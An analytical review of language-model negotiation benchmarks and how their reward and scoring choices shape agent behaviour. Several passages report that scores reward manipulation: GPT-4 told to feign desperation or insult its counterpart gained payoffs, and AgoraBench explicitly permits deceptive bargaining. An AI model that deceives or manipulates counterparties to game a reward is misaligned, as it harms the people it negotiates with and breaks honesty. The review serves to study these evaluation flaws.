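To train their act-based agents, He and colleagues had to assume limits for both sides: 70% of the listing price for the seller and the full listing price for the buyer. If these are the true limits, failing to reach a deal is worth −1 to every buyer. For the seller it is worth −0.2, −1 or −5, depending on whether the buyer's target is 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 times the listing price. The training penalty of −1 is therefore correct for all buyers, but for sellers only when the buyer's target is 0.7 times the listing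 price.

Later researchers set these limits in other ways. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* reuses the 1,402 listings but draws both limits at random. For the television, the seller's limit would fall between $82.50 and $123.75, and the buyer's between $55 and $288.75. About 73% of those buyers would have limits below $225 and should refuse to pay that price. Under the 2018 assumptions, the same price leaves the buyer $50 better off and the seller $32.50 better off.

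Other papers kept the targets but changed the scale. In *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) score a buyer on the sale-to-list ratio, which runs from 0 at the listing price to 1 at the buyer's target. The television deal scores 0.60. A failed negotiation scores 0, the same as paying the full listing price, which scores −1 on the 2018 scale. *UP-NRPA* (2026) uses the same ratio and also gives a failed negotiation 0. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) rewards a selling agent with the agreed price divided by the listing price, or 0 if there is no deal. Failing to sell the television therefore earns the same reward as giving it away, which would score −5.6 on the 2018 scale, so training on this reward encourages an agent to accept almost any offer.

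Newer data can avoid the problem. *Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs* (Xia, He and colleagues, 2024) defines gains for both buyer and seller, and its Amazon price dataset supplies the limits needed to calculate them. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes each of the dataset's 930 products as having a baseline cost for the seller and a maximum budget for the buyer.

### Why people walked away

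The utility-trained agents learned to state a price and refuse to move. The word-based agent usually opened with "i can pick it up" and then offered its target price. Its chats averaged 2.5 turns, compared with 10.2 between people. He et al. trained these agents against a fixed imitation model that often gave in after a few turns of insistence, whereas people became annoyed and left. The training reward included a penalty for failure, but agents would seldom incur it against a partner that usually yields. The 2017 agents had learned the same habit from the same kind of partner.

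The imitation model gave in easily in a chat about a Fitbit activity tracker listed at $60. Playing the buyer, the word-based version offered $52, was refused once and agreed to pay $60, for a score of −1. The rule-assisted agent avoided both faults because its rule made it concede a little each time. Hard opening demands don't have to prevent deals if concessions follow. Among the five models from 2025 tested in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, the one with the largest surplus share also had the highest agreement rate. It opened far above its cost and then came down in measured steps.

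Simulated partners that yield too easily remain a problem. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Training Against Soft Users*, compared ways of training small language models, using CraigslistBargain among other tasks. Against compliant simulated users, a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained by imitation succeeded in 72.6% of negotiations, and a version trained against a user model that had learned, through rewards, to resist reasonably succeeded in 72.8%. Against more difficult users, which were also simulated, the rates were 54.7% and 64.1%.

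### Training for equal outcomes

He et al. conclude that the act-based agents optimised their rewards while staying reasonably human-like. But in their own CraigslistBargain results, training for fairness worsened the act-based imitation agent's fairness score from −0.12 to −0.56 and the word-based agent's from −0.64 to −1.24. Both fairness-trained agents conceded too much to people. As sellers they could not see the buyer's target, so the act-based agent tended to wait for the buyer to name a price first, which may have shifted its deals in the buyer's favour.

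The reward may also have been badly scaled. A deal at either side's target has a fairness of −2, which is worse than the −1 for no deal. If He and colleagues applied the reward as they describe it, the word-based agent would have scored higher by refusing every deal than it actually did.

The same nine types of agent also played Deal or No Deal with people. The averages here appear to count failed talks as 0, since otherwise agents that insist on their demands would have earned only about 3 points per deal. Joint points are calculated.

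| Negotiator | Human-likeness | Own points | Partner's points | Joint points | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.6 | 5.5 | 5.3 | 10.8 | 78% |
| Imitation, words | 3.8 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 9.7 | 70% |
| Imitation, acts | 3.2 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 10.2 | 67% |
| Acts with rules | 4.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 10.4 | 72% |
| Utility-trained, words | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 4.7 | 33% |
| Utility-trained, acts | 2.8 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 5.6 | 38% |
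| Fairness-trained, words | 3.2 | 5.7 | 5.9 | 11.6 | 79% |
| Fairness-trained, acts | 3.5 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 9.6 | 77% |
| Length-trained, words | 1.6 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 6.3 | 48% |
| Length-trained, acts | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 5.6 | 54% |

The word-based agent trained for fairness earned the most points, left its partners with the most and closed the most deals. It earned almost twice as much as the word-based agent trained to maximise its own points. Most of its offers were reasonable, and people accepted them quickly. The agents trained to maximise their own points are weaker than those Lewis and colleagues built in 2017, because He and colleagues left out the planning method and the imitation updates that the 2017 team had mixed into training to keep the language natural.

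Fairness training did not help the act-based agent in the same way. Its partners scored 1.2 points more than it did, the widest gap of any agent, while the imitation agent it started from had a gap of 0.2. Its gap is the widest partly because the figures include failed negotiations, in which both sides get 0. Per agreed deal, its gap is about 1.6 points, smaller than the utility-trained agents' 3.3 and 2.6 but still well above the imitation agent's 0.3.

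### A seller that aims for the even split

*A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies* (Shea and Yu, 2024) made fairness the goal again, this time with explicit reservation prices. It uses a business-school exercise in which a buyer and seller negotiate over a used car. The seller may not accept less than $12,500 and the buyer may not pay more than $13,500, so every deal between those limits divides $1,000. The agent plays the seller and aims for the deal with the highest egalitarian welfare, which here is a price of $13,000.

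The agent cannot see the buyer's limit, so it estimates the surplus from the offers so far. GPT-3.5 then suggests five plausible prices, and a search procedure explores where each might lead. A small neural network trained through self-play evaluates the resulting positions. Shea and Yu assign each side a value of $100 if there is no deal, because people would often rather walk away than accept a deal that gives them very little.

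The network's reward is the amount by which the smaller of the two surpluses exceeds that $100, with a minus sign if the agent gets less than the even split. A $600–$400 division in the agent's favour therefore earns +300, and the reverse earns −300. But a $200–$800 division, which is worse for the agent, earns only −100, so below the even split the penalty gets smaller as the agent's share shrinks.

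Thirty people bought the car from this agent and from GPT-4:

| Seller | Average price | Seller's surplus (arithmetic) | Buyer's surplus (arithmetic) | Average gap, share of the $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $12,702 | $202 | $798 | 0.61 |
| Fairness-driven agent | $13,032 | $532 | $468 | 0.30 |

The fairness-driven agent halved the gap by claiming $330 more for itself, while the joint surplus stayed at $1,000. GPT-4 had been the weaker party, and participants complained that it was too easy to bargain with. In this case, the fairness-driven agent would score higher than GPT-4 on both its own gain and fairness. Participants rated the two sellers about equally as negotiators (4.10 for the fairness-driven agent and 3.97 for GPT-4) and on how human-like they seemed (3.93 and 3.97).

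Shea and Yu measured the gap deal by deal, which gives a very different result from the 2018 method. The fairness-driven agent's average price was $32 from the even split, which would be a gap of 0.06. The average gap across individual deals was 0.30, because prices that favoured the seller and prices that favoured the buyer cancelled out in the average price. In 100 simulated sales to a GPT-4 buyer, a GPT-4 seller also averaged within $32 of the even split, but its average gap was 0.57, compared with 0.12 for the fairness-driven agent.

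The results from chats with people exclude some failures. Shea and Yu removed chats in which their agent's components for reading or writing prices failed. This eliminated every case where the agent had sold below its limit, so they removed GPT-4's below-limit sales to match. They also dropped chats in which a person quit when a profitable price was available, judging this irrational or a misunderstanding. Only GPT-4 lost chats under that rule. The comparison therefore measures how the two sellers divided the surplus in completed deals, and leaves out how often people walked away from each.

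## NegotiationArena and AgoraBench: scores that count one side's gain

NegotiationArena and AgoraBench both rank models mainly by what one side gets. NegotiationArena is a platform on which language models bargain with each other. Shea and Yu left some failed talks out of one comparison, but one of NegotiationArena's two main scores leaves out all of them, along with every even split. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) used the platform to compare GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Claude 2.1, all long since superseded. AgoraBench, a benchmark from February 2026, scores only the buyer.

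### Three games and two scores

In NegotiationArena's resource exchange game, one player starts with 25 items of type X and 5 of type Y, and the other with 5 X and 25 Y. Each tries to end up with as many items as possible. In the ultimatum game, the first player has $100 and proposes a split. The players can make counter-offers, unlike in the classical version, which allows only one offer. Both get nothing if they never agree. In the buyer-seller game, an object costs the seller 40 units of an invented currency and is worth 60 to the buyer, and neither player knows the other's figure.

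Bianchi and colleagues ran 60 negotiations for each ordered pair of models in each game and reported two scores. Payoff is an agent's average gain over all games, where a buyer's gain, for example, is 60 minus the price. Win rate is the share of games, excluding ties, in which the agent gains more than its counterpart. Failed negotiations and even splits count as ties.

Suppose four buyers each negotiate five times over the object. A buyer wins when the price is below 50.

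| Buyer | Five negotiations | Win rate | Average payoff | Average joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pays 49 four times and 59 once | 80% | 9.0 | 20 |
| B | pays 41 twice and 51 three times | 40% | 13.0 | 20 |
| C | pays 49 once, no deal four times | 100% | 2.2 | 4 |
| D | pays 50 five times | undefined | 10.0 | 20 |

Buyer C has a perfect win rate but the lowest payoff, and it destroys four-fifths of the joint surplus. Buyer D closes every deal on equal terms and has no win rate. Buyer A wins twice as often as B but earns less, because a win by one unit counts as much as a win by nine.

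In the resource exchange game, payoff also misses mutual gains. Every item counts as one whoever holds it, so the two players always have 60 between them. Suppose instead that an X were useful only when paired with a Y, so that each player started with five useful pairs. Bianchi and colleagues describe GPT-4 offering ten of its plentiful items for three scarce ones. That trade would leave GPT-4 with eight pairs and its counterpart with 15, so both would gain, but NegotiationArena records it as a loss of seven items for GPT-4.

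Such trades may explain an odd result. Averaged over both seats and all counterparts, the published figures for this game give:

| Model | Win rate (arithmetic) | Average change in items (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 59.3% | +0.62 |
| GPT-4 | 58.5% | −0.37 |
| Claude 2.1 | 55.3% | +0.46 |
| GPT-3.5 | 26.8% | −0.71 |

GPT-4 won more than half of its decided games but lost items on average. In the ultimatum game, Claude 2 as first player won 97% of its decided games against GPT-3.5 but averaged $49.70, less than an even split. GPT-3.5 won 84% against Claude 2 and averaged $59.20.

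Bianchi and colleagues call GPT-4 the best negotiator overall. It was certainly the best buyer, paying 41 on average when the possible range was 40 to 60. But some buyers gained because the seller was confused. In a fifth of its buyer-seller games, GPT-3.5 apparently mistook its production cost of 40 for the price it was supposed to get. Sellers could profit from mistakes too. When the buyer's limit was about ten times the seller's cost, GPT-4 buyers offered more than the asking price in 41% of trials.

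In another test, Bianchi and colleagues swapped the two values, so that the seller needed at least 60 and the buyer should have paid no more than 40. The correct result was no deal, but the models still traded at prices above 40. The researchers took the results to show that GPT-4 was the toughest seller. A buyer that walked away would have received no credit in its win rate.

### Feigned desperation and insults

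NegotiationArena also provides direct evidence on whether these scores reward manipulation. Bianchi and colleagues had GPT-4 play against itself and gave only the second player a new instruction. They told it either to fake desperation and beg, or to be cunning and sly and to humiliate and insult its counterpart.

Pretending to be desperate raised payoffs by 20% against the standard GPT-4. In the buyer-seller game, any such gain for the buyer reduces the seller's surplus by the same amount. Win rate could not reflect that gain, because the buyer won every decided game with or without the tactic.

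Hostility showed the opposite pattern in the ultimatum game. An ordinary second player never won, since the most it got was an even split. The hostile player won 82% of decided games. In one, it called an offer of $50 "barely an improvement" and ended up with $60. But its average payoff was about $49, because some talks failed and left both sides with nothing.

Bianchi and colleagues do not state how many talks failed. If the hostile player had averaged $65 per deal, as it did in another published game, an average of $49 would mean that about a quarter of the talks failed. The first player would then have averaged about $26. Judged by win rate, the hostile player would look very successful, although both players would have earned more with an even split every time.

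The two conditions differed only in the second player's instructions, so the tactics caused the change in results. This is stronger evidence than the correlation between lie rates and surplus shares in PieArena, but it covers only one model from 2023, which played both sides and was told to use these tactics as the second player. It shows that the scores reward manipulation, but not that models aiming for a higher score would manipulate without being told to.

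### The same games in four languages

In January 2026, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Language of Bargaining*, reran the three games with GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They told the agents to bargain only in Hindi, Gujarati or Punjabi, and used English as the baseline. With 30 games for each ordered pair of different models, this came to 4,320 games. The three main measures did not order the languages alike:

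| Game | Agreement rate, highest first | First player's payoff | First player's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum | English, Hindi, Punjabi, Gujarati | Punjabi, English, Hindi, Gujarati | Punjabi, English, Hindi, Gujarati |
| Buyer-seller | Hindi, Punjabi, Gujarati, English | Hindi, Punjabi, Gujarati, English | English, Hindi, Punjabi, Gujarati |
| Resource exchange | Punjabi, Hindi, English, Gujarati | Hindi, English, Punjabi, Gujarati | Hindi, Punjabi, English, Gujarati |

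Average surplus and win rate conflict most in the buyer-seller game. Sellers bargaining in English had the smallest average surplus, 7.1 out of 20, but the highest win rate, 41%. Sellers bargaining in Gujarati averaged 7.9 and won 32%. Many of these differences are small, however, and no difference in surplus between languages in this game is statistically significant. There is firmer evidence that the agreement rate in the ultimatum game was lower in Punjabi (87%) and Gujarati (84%) than in English (93%).

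Punjabi's first place on ultimatum payoff probably comes from the way the study scored failed talks. Under the stated rules, a rejected offer leaves both players with zero, so with 87% agreement the two average payoffs should total about $87, but they total $97. In a rerun with a reworded prompt, only 70% of Punjabi talks ended in agreement, yet the first player won 71% of games and the payoffs again totalled $97. Most likely, the first player kept the $100 in most failed talks, and these counted as wins. Scoring those talks as zero would lower the first player's average from $63 to $53 in Punjabi and from $62 to $57 in English, which would put English first.

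Agents also traded more in the resource exchange game when they bargained in the Indian languages, moving 18.6 to 18.8 items per game compared with 16.1 in English. Sinha and colleagues treat this game as the cooperative one, where the sides can look for trades that suit both. But they score payoff by counting items, so the two sides' average payoffs add up to 60 in every language, and more trade cannot raise the total.

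### AgoraBench's markets and the MERIT score

AgoraBench replaces the win with a score for the buyer's satisfaction. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, built it around nine products, from cameras to wine, and nine market settings. The simplest is a plain sale of one item. The other eight come from four conditions, each with either one item or four similar items on offer:

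- **Deceptive:** either side may misrepresent the facts.
- **Monopoly:** the buyer has no other seller to turn to.
- **Instalment:** the buyer can spread the payments.
- **Negative perception:** the seller has a bad reputation, for instance after a scandal.

The last three conditions also permit deception. The published camera prompts allow both the buyer and the seller to be "deceptive" and "cunning".

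The score, called MERIT, has three parts. Let W be the most the buyer will pay, c the seller's cost, a the seller's first asking price and p the price they agree on.

- **Consumer surplus** is CS = (W − p) / (W − c), the buyer's share of the maximum joint surplus.
- **Negotiation power** is NP = (a − p) / (a − c), which measures how far the buyer brought the price down from the first ask towards the seller's cost.
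- **Acquisition ratio**, AR, measures how similar the purchased item is to the one the buyer wanted. A language model turns each item into a list of numbers, and the ratio is the cosine similarity of the two lists. It equals 1 for the desired item. For a buyer who wants a DSLR camera, a digital camera scores 0.78 and a film camera 0.57.

MERIT = 1.0139 × CS + 0.8812 × NP + 1.1049 × AR

The maximum is 3, and a failed negotiation scores 0. One published dialogue concerns a camera with an asking price of $550 and a buyer's limit of $500. If the seller's cost is $400, the possible results are:

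| Price | Buyer's surplus | Seller's surplus | CS | NP | MERIT (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $100 | $0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| $450 | $50 | $50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 2.20 |
| $480 (the deal reached) | $20 | $80 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 1.72 |
| $500 | $0 | $100 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 1.40 |
| No deal | $0 | $0 | – | – | 0.00 |

### Whose preferences set the weights

Oh and colleagues argue that profit alone doesn't capture what people care about. A buyer choosing among several products may value getting the right one more than paying the lowest price. To find out how much each matters, they surveyed 180 workers on Mechanical Turk, 20 for each product, and kept the answers of those who passed an attention check. Each worker read 20 pairs of negotiations. In ten pairs, both buyers bought the desired item but at different prices, and in the rest they bought different items.

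The researchers then fitted the weights with a Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for turning pairwise choices into scores. The model subtracts the second negotiation's CS, NP and AR from the first's, multiplies each difference by its weight and adds the results to get d. It predicts that a person will prefer the first negotiation with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). The researchers chose the weights that made the workers' actual choices most likely, then rescaled them to add up to 3.

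MERIT predicted the choices better than profit did, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.80 against 0.68, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The improvement supports counting which item the buyer got. It is weaker evidence for counting negotiation power, because CS and NP both fall in a straight line as the price of a given item rises, so they always rank two deals for that item the same way.

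Workers had to answer all three survey questions from the buyer's side. The first, for instance, was which negotiation seemed more favourable "in buyer perspective". Counterparts gave no ratings, unlike in the MIT negotiation competition. The "human preferences" in MERIT are therefore those of people imagining themselves as the buyer.

The formula includes the seller's cost, but any gain to the seller lowers the buyer's score. When the buyer gets the desired camera in the example, the formula simplifies to 3 − 0.016 × (seller's surplus in dollars), so the score is highest when the seller gains nothing. The score rewards meeting the seller's interests only indirectly, because the buyer gets 0 if the seller refuses to sell.

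The score of zero for a failed negotiation is also an assumption. Oh and colleagues justify it as the opportunity cost of an impasse, but their survey compared purchases only with other purchases, so it could not show how much worse people consider a failed negotiation. When only one item is for sale, AR is always 1, so closing any deal effectively adds a bonus of 1.10. A buyer who pays $500 for the camera gains nothing but scores 1.40, and a buyer who pays $550, which is $50 over the limit, would still score more than one who walks away.

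### Which models lead

The first round of tests used models from 2024 and earlier, and each model's scores are averaged over the nine settings. The last column divides MERIT by the agreement rate, which roughly removes the effect of failed talks.

| Buyer | MERIT | Agreement rate | MERIT per deal (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.38 | 80.3% | 1.72 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.26 | 88.5% | 1.42 |
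| GPT-4o | 1.25 | 83.9% | 1.49 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.24 | 79.0% | 1.57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.04 | 69.6% | 1.50 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo ranks second on MERIT but last per deal. It bought on worse terms than the others, but it bought more often, and any purchase adds a lot to the score. Among six newer buyers facing a DeepSeek-V3.2 seller, Gemini 3 Flash led the single-item markets with 1.87. GPT-5.1 was just behind with 1.85 and led the markets with several items.

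Oh and colleagues report that allowing deception raised buyers' MERIT by about 0.10 and agreement by 10.6 percentage points. The rise in agreement seems to come mostly from differences in the number of items for sale. When the deceptive market had one item, like the plain market, the five buyers' average agreement rate was 78.6%, against 78.4% in the plain market. Their average MERIT was 0.07 higher, though GPT-4o's was lower. Since sellers could deceive too, these results give little evidence that deception benefits the agent using it.

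### Telling the buyer its score

The researchers also put the MERIT formula in the buyer's prompt as a private reward. They instructed the buyer to estimate the seller's cost, aim for a price close to it and avoid a failed deal. They compared this with the common ReAct method, in which the model reasons before each action, and with Xia and colleagues' OG-Narrator, which raises the buyer's offer on a fixed schedule from 50% to 100% of the buyer's budget.

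MERIT feedback greatly increased the older models' agreement rates. In single-item markets, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and the two Gemini models closed between 63% and 87% of negotiations with ReAct. With MERIT feedback, all five buyers averaged 99.2%. With several items, the average rose from 90.3% to 99.6%. The newer models had less room to improve. With one item, their agreement rate went from 96.4% to 96.6%, while their average MERIT rose from 1.58 to 1.75. With several items, their agreement rate went from 92.0% to 96.1% and their average MERIT from 1.54 to 1.79.

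For three of the newer buyers, Oh and colleagues also published prices and profits in the single-item markets. Profit here is the buyer's average surplus per negotiation, counting failed talks as zero.

| Buyer and method | MERIT | Agreement rate | Average price | Buyer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, ReAct | 1.85 | 99.6% | $278.60 | $22.50 |
| GPT-5.1, OG-Narrator | 1.42 | 50.4% | $184.70 | $25.10 |
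| GPT-5.1, MERIT feedback | 2.03 | 99.1% | $270.10 | $30.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ReAct | 1.68 | 100% | $286.70 | $14.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, OG-Narrator | 0.33 | 12.2% | $176.30 | $6.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, MERIT feedback | 1.87 | 99.8% | $276.90 | $24.10 |
| Sonnet 4.5, ReAct | 1.46 | 99.8% | $295.00 | $6.10 |
| Sonnet 4.5, OG-Narrator | 1.86 | 67.1% | $218.00 | $40.60 |
| Sonnet 4.5, MERIT feedback | 1.78 | 99.8% | $281.50 | $19.60 |

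Sonnet 4.5 closed 99.8% of its talks with both ReAct and MERIT feedback, but with MERIT its profit as the buyer rose by $13.50 and the average price fell by the same amount, so its gain came from the seller. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 show the same transfer, with very slightly fewer deals. By contrast, the older models' extra deals created surplus that would have been lost if the talks had failed, and sellers may have shared in it.

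MERIT and profit also rank OG-Narrator and ReAct differently for GPT-5.1. The model earned more with OG-Narrator ($25.10) than with ReAct ($22.50), but its MERIT score was far lower because half the talks failed. A buyer who cared only about money would prefer OG-Narrator, but the sellers, who lost half their sales, would not. MERIT's ranking matches the sellers' preference here only because it penalises the buyer so heavily for leaving without the item.

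The survey weights may contribute little to the gains. In a separate test against a Gemini 1.5 Pro seller, Oh and colleagues left out the formula and told the buyer to consider the seller's likely cost, flexibility and reaction. With one item for sale, GPT-4o's MERIT score rose from 1.12 to 1.64 with this prompt and to 1.61 with the formula. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 1.83 with the prompt and 1.76 with the formula.

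Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark neglects the seller's objectives. They also warn that evaluating or tuning agents under rules that allow misrepresentation could teach deployed agents to lie. MERIT, like the scores described earlier, includes no term for honesty.

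## LLM-Deliberation: multi-party games rescored by three welfare measures

LLM-Deliberation has six parties, whereas every benchmark described so far has two. A deal can count as a success even if one of the six would have been better off without it. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2023) and published the final version of the paper at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024. Two groups at the University of Amsterdam have since rerun the benchmark with newer models and added measures of efficiency and fairness.

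### Six parties and five issues

The base game adapts HarborCo, a classroom negotiation exercise, into a dispute over building a sports complex. In a reworded version with the same scores, a company called Eventix wants to build a coastal sports zone in Aberdeen. It negotiates with the government ministry that would give it a grant for the project, the city's governor, a workers' union, an environmental group called the Green Alliance, and neighbouring cities that fear losing tourists.

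The five issues are the grant, the location, environmental protection, compensation for the other cities, and hiring preferences for union members. Each has three to five options, which gives 720 possible deals. Every party has a secret table of points and a minimum total that it may accept. This is how the six tables score one deal:

| Party | Grant of £1.5 billion | Mixed on- and offshore site | Enhanced environment | £200 million compensation | Half of jobs for union | Total | Minimum |
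|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eventix | 29 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 57 | 55 |
| Ministry | 26 | 11 | 25 | 15 | 4 | 81 | 65 |
| Other cities | 8 | 4 | 0 | 30 | 6 | 48 | 31 |
| Green Alliance | 0 | 22 | 55 | 0 | 0 | 77 | 50 |
| Governor | 30 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 54 | 30 |
| Union | 20 | 20 | 0 | 6 | 25 | 71 | 50 |

Eventix opens with its ideal deal. The agents then take 24 turns in random order, reasoning in a private scratchpad before each public message. They may describe their priorities but not reveal their points. At the end, Eventix alone proposes the final deal. The other agents do not vote on it, and the program checks whether it meets everyone's minimum.

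The deal succeeds if at least five of the six parties reach their minimum scores, including Eventix and the ministry, which both have vetoes. The paper requires scores to exceed the minimums, but its code also accepts scores equal to them. Eventix gets a 10-point bonus if all the other parties accept. If the deal fails, each party normally receives its minimum score as its best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA).

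### A success that leaves one party out

By these rules, 55 of the 720 deals succeed, and only 12 of them satisfy all six parties. The other 43 leave one party with less than it would get from no deal. According to the published tables, that party is the Green Alliance in 20 deals, the union in 15 and the other cities in 8.

Eventix can gain from such a deal. If it drops the £200 million compensation from the deal above, its score rises from 57 to 70. The cities' score falls to 18, which is 13 below their minimum, but the deal still succeeds. The next table compares these two deals with one that keeps the compensation, puts the site onshore and preserves the environment without enhancing it. All figures are calculated from the published tables and exclude Eventix's bonus.

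| Measure | No compensation | £200 million compensation | Compensation, onshore site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eventix's score | 70 | 57 | 56 |
| Other cities' score | 18 | 48 | 54 |
| Parties at or above their minimum | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Sum of scores | 356 | 388 | 355 |
| Lowest score | 18 | 48 | 51 |
| Lowest surplus | −13 | 2 | 1 |
| Product of scores, billions | 25 | 65 | 41 |
| Pareto optimal | yes | yes | yes |

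The success rate is the same for all three deals. The sum of scores is one point higher for the deal that sacrifices the cities than for the onshore deal, which satisfies everyone. The minimum and the product both rank the onshore deal higher.

The minimum score across parties works best as a welfare measure when each party's BATNA is subtracted first. Suppose the parties agree on a grant of £1.5 billion, a mixed site, a preserved environment, £100 million in compensation and all jobs for the union. The cities have the lowest score, 39, but this is above their BATNA of 31. The Green Alliance loses out, because its score of 47 is below its BATNA of 50. A product of surpluses needs a different precaution, because two parties' negative surpluses can multiply to give a positive result.

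### Greedy parties and saboteurs

The default instructions are to compromise and to prefer any deal above the agent's minimum to no deal. A greedy agent has the same BATNA, but its instructions are to score as high as possible. A saboteur gets more points from a failed negotiation than from any deal, since a deal is worth at most 100 points. It tries to isolate another party by proposing terms that this party will oppose but others may support. The researchers choose the target in some games, and the saboteur chooses it in others.

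In Abdelnabi and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 agents succeeded in 81% of games when all of them compromised. The success rate fell to 57% when the environmental group was greedy and to 27% when the proposer was greedy. It fell to 63% with a saboteur who had no specific target and to 58% with one who targeted a single party, although success in these games required only the five other parties to reach their minimums. The targeted party also scored less in the final deals.

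*[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (Pollo, Kapetangeorgis et al., 2026; first published in 2025) found that an untargeted saboteur raised the success rate of GPT-4o mini, a weaker model, from 55% to 90%. None of those deals satisfied all six parties, and the union ended about 34 points below the group's aggregate score. Judged by success rate alone, the saboteur would seem to have helped the group.

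A party can also be at a disadvantage when the agents run on different models. When Abdelnabi and colleagues gave some roles to GPT-3.5 and the rest to GPT-4, the GPT-3.5 agents could score lower than GPT-4 agents had in the same roles.

### Which models lead

*Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (García, Hájková and colleagues, 2025) is the other reproduction. It tested ten models with ten games each, while Pollo and colleagues tested 14 with 20 games each. In every game, the same model played all six parties. Each cell below gives the percentage of base games in which at least five parties reached their minimums, followed by the percentage in which all six did. Newer models have since replaced nearly all of the models listed.

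| Model | Original study | García and colleagues' rerun | Pollo and colleagues' rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81 / 33 | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 20 / 8 | | |
| Gemini Pro | 45 / 0 | | |
| Llama 2 70B | 76 / 19 | | |
| Llama 2 13B | 57 / 10 | no result | 30 / 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 60 / 21 | 40 / 10 | |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 65 / 17 | | 30 / 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | | 80 / 0 | 55 / 5 |
| GPT-4o | | | 75 / 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | | 70 / 10 | 60 / 0 |
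| Llama 3.1 8B | | 44 / 11 | |
| Llama 3 8B | | | 25 / 0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | | | 85 / 0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | | 60 / 30 | |
| Qwen2.5 7B | | 30 / 10 | 65 / 25 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | | 30 / 30 | |
| Phi-4 | | 30 / 0 | 25 / 5 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | | | 10 / 10 |
| Mistral Small | | | 80 / 0 |
| Ministral 8B | | | 25 / 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Llama 70B | | | 90 / 65 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Qwen 32B | | | 95 / 55 |
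| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | | 0 / 0 | |

The models' ranking changes in both reruns when a deal has to satisfy every party. García and colleagues' top three were, in order, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B, and requiring unanimity reverses that order. In Pollo and colleagues' results, the top two models, both from DeepSeek, swap places, and Qwen2.5 72B and Mistral Small fall from third and fourth to joint last.

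A success rate of 55% over only 20 games has a 95% confidence interval of about 34% to 74%, so the swap between the two DeepSeek models may be chance. Qwen2.5 72B's drop from 85% to zero is too large to be chance. All 17 of its successful deals left at least one party below its minimum.

### Why Pareto membership says little with six parties

García and colleagues judged a deal's quality by whether it was on the Pareto front, the set of all Pareto-optimal deals. They applied this test to the possible deals in each game, not to the deals that models reached, so it does not produce a ranking of models. In the base game, they found that 705 of the 720 possible deals were on the front, judging by points alone.

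The Pareto front is so large because a deal is excluded only if another deal is at least as good for all six parties and better for at least one. If Eventix and the ministry were the only parties, 16 of the 720 deals would be Pareto optimal (calculated from their tables). Both prefer to give the union no hiring preference, so removing one from any deal would make both better off. Once the union is a party too, removing it makes the union worse off, so the change no longer rules the deal out. Each additional party can block improvements in the same way. If parties' preferences were random and independent, one deal would beat another for both of two parties 1 time in 4, but for all six parties only 1 time in 64.

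Eventix's ideal deal passes the test because no other deal gives Eventix its full 100 points. The cities and the Green Alliance get nothing from it, and the six scores add up to 240, compared with 388 for the deal in the score sheet.

The test also doesn't show how far a failing deal falls short. In the seven-item game described at the start, a division worth (5, 7) fails because (6, 7) is available. A division worth (3, 4), which gives the agent the books and the counterpart everything else, also fails, but it is much worse because swapping the two shares would give (7, 6). AgenticPay, a later benchmark, measures distance from the frontier in two-party contracts.

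García and colleagues also recalculated the front with each failed deal scored at the parties' minimums, which is what they would actually receive. No failed deal then remained on the front, because a deal that satisfies everyone is better. In the base game, 62 of the 77 deals they counted as acceptable were on the front. In the three other games, the share ranged from 34 of 89 to 47 of 57. The 77 include 22 deals in which Eventix reaches its minimum only with the bonus for unanimity (calculated), which explains the difference from the original 55.

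They conclude that the agents have no collective incentive to improve a deal once it is acceptable, but this is true only of improvements that leave no party worse off. In their figures, the average score per party in acceptable base-game deals ranges from 51.5 to 69.8, so the parties' combined total can rise by more than 100 points if some accept slightly lower scores.

Another measure, the Gini coefficient, tracks inequality. It is 0 when all parties score the same and approaches 1 when one party takes nearly everything. It was highest in games with greedy agents. It was about the same in games with a saboteur as in games where everyone compromised, so it did not reveal the saboteur.

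### Sum, minimum and product in the second reproduction

Pollo and colleagues plotted the three measures over the course of the talks for two models. The sum varied widely and tended to fall with Phi-3.5 mini, but rose slowly and steadily with a more successful model. The minimum and the product largely followed the sum in both cases, which the researchers took as evidence that no single party was dominating.

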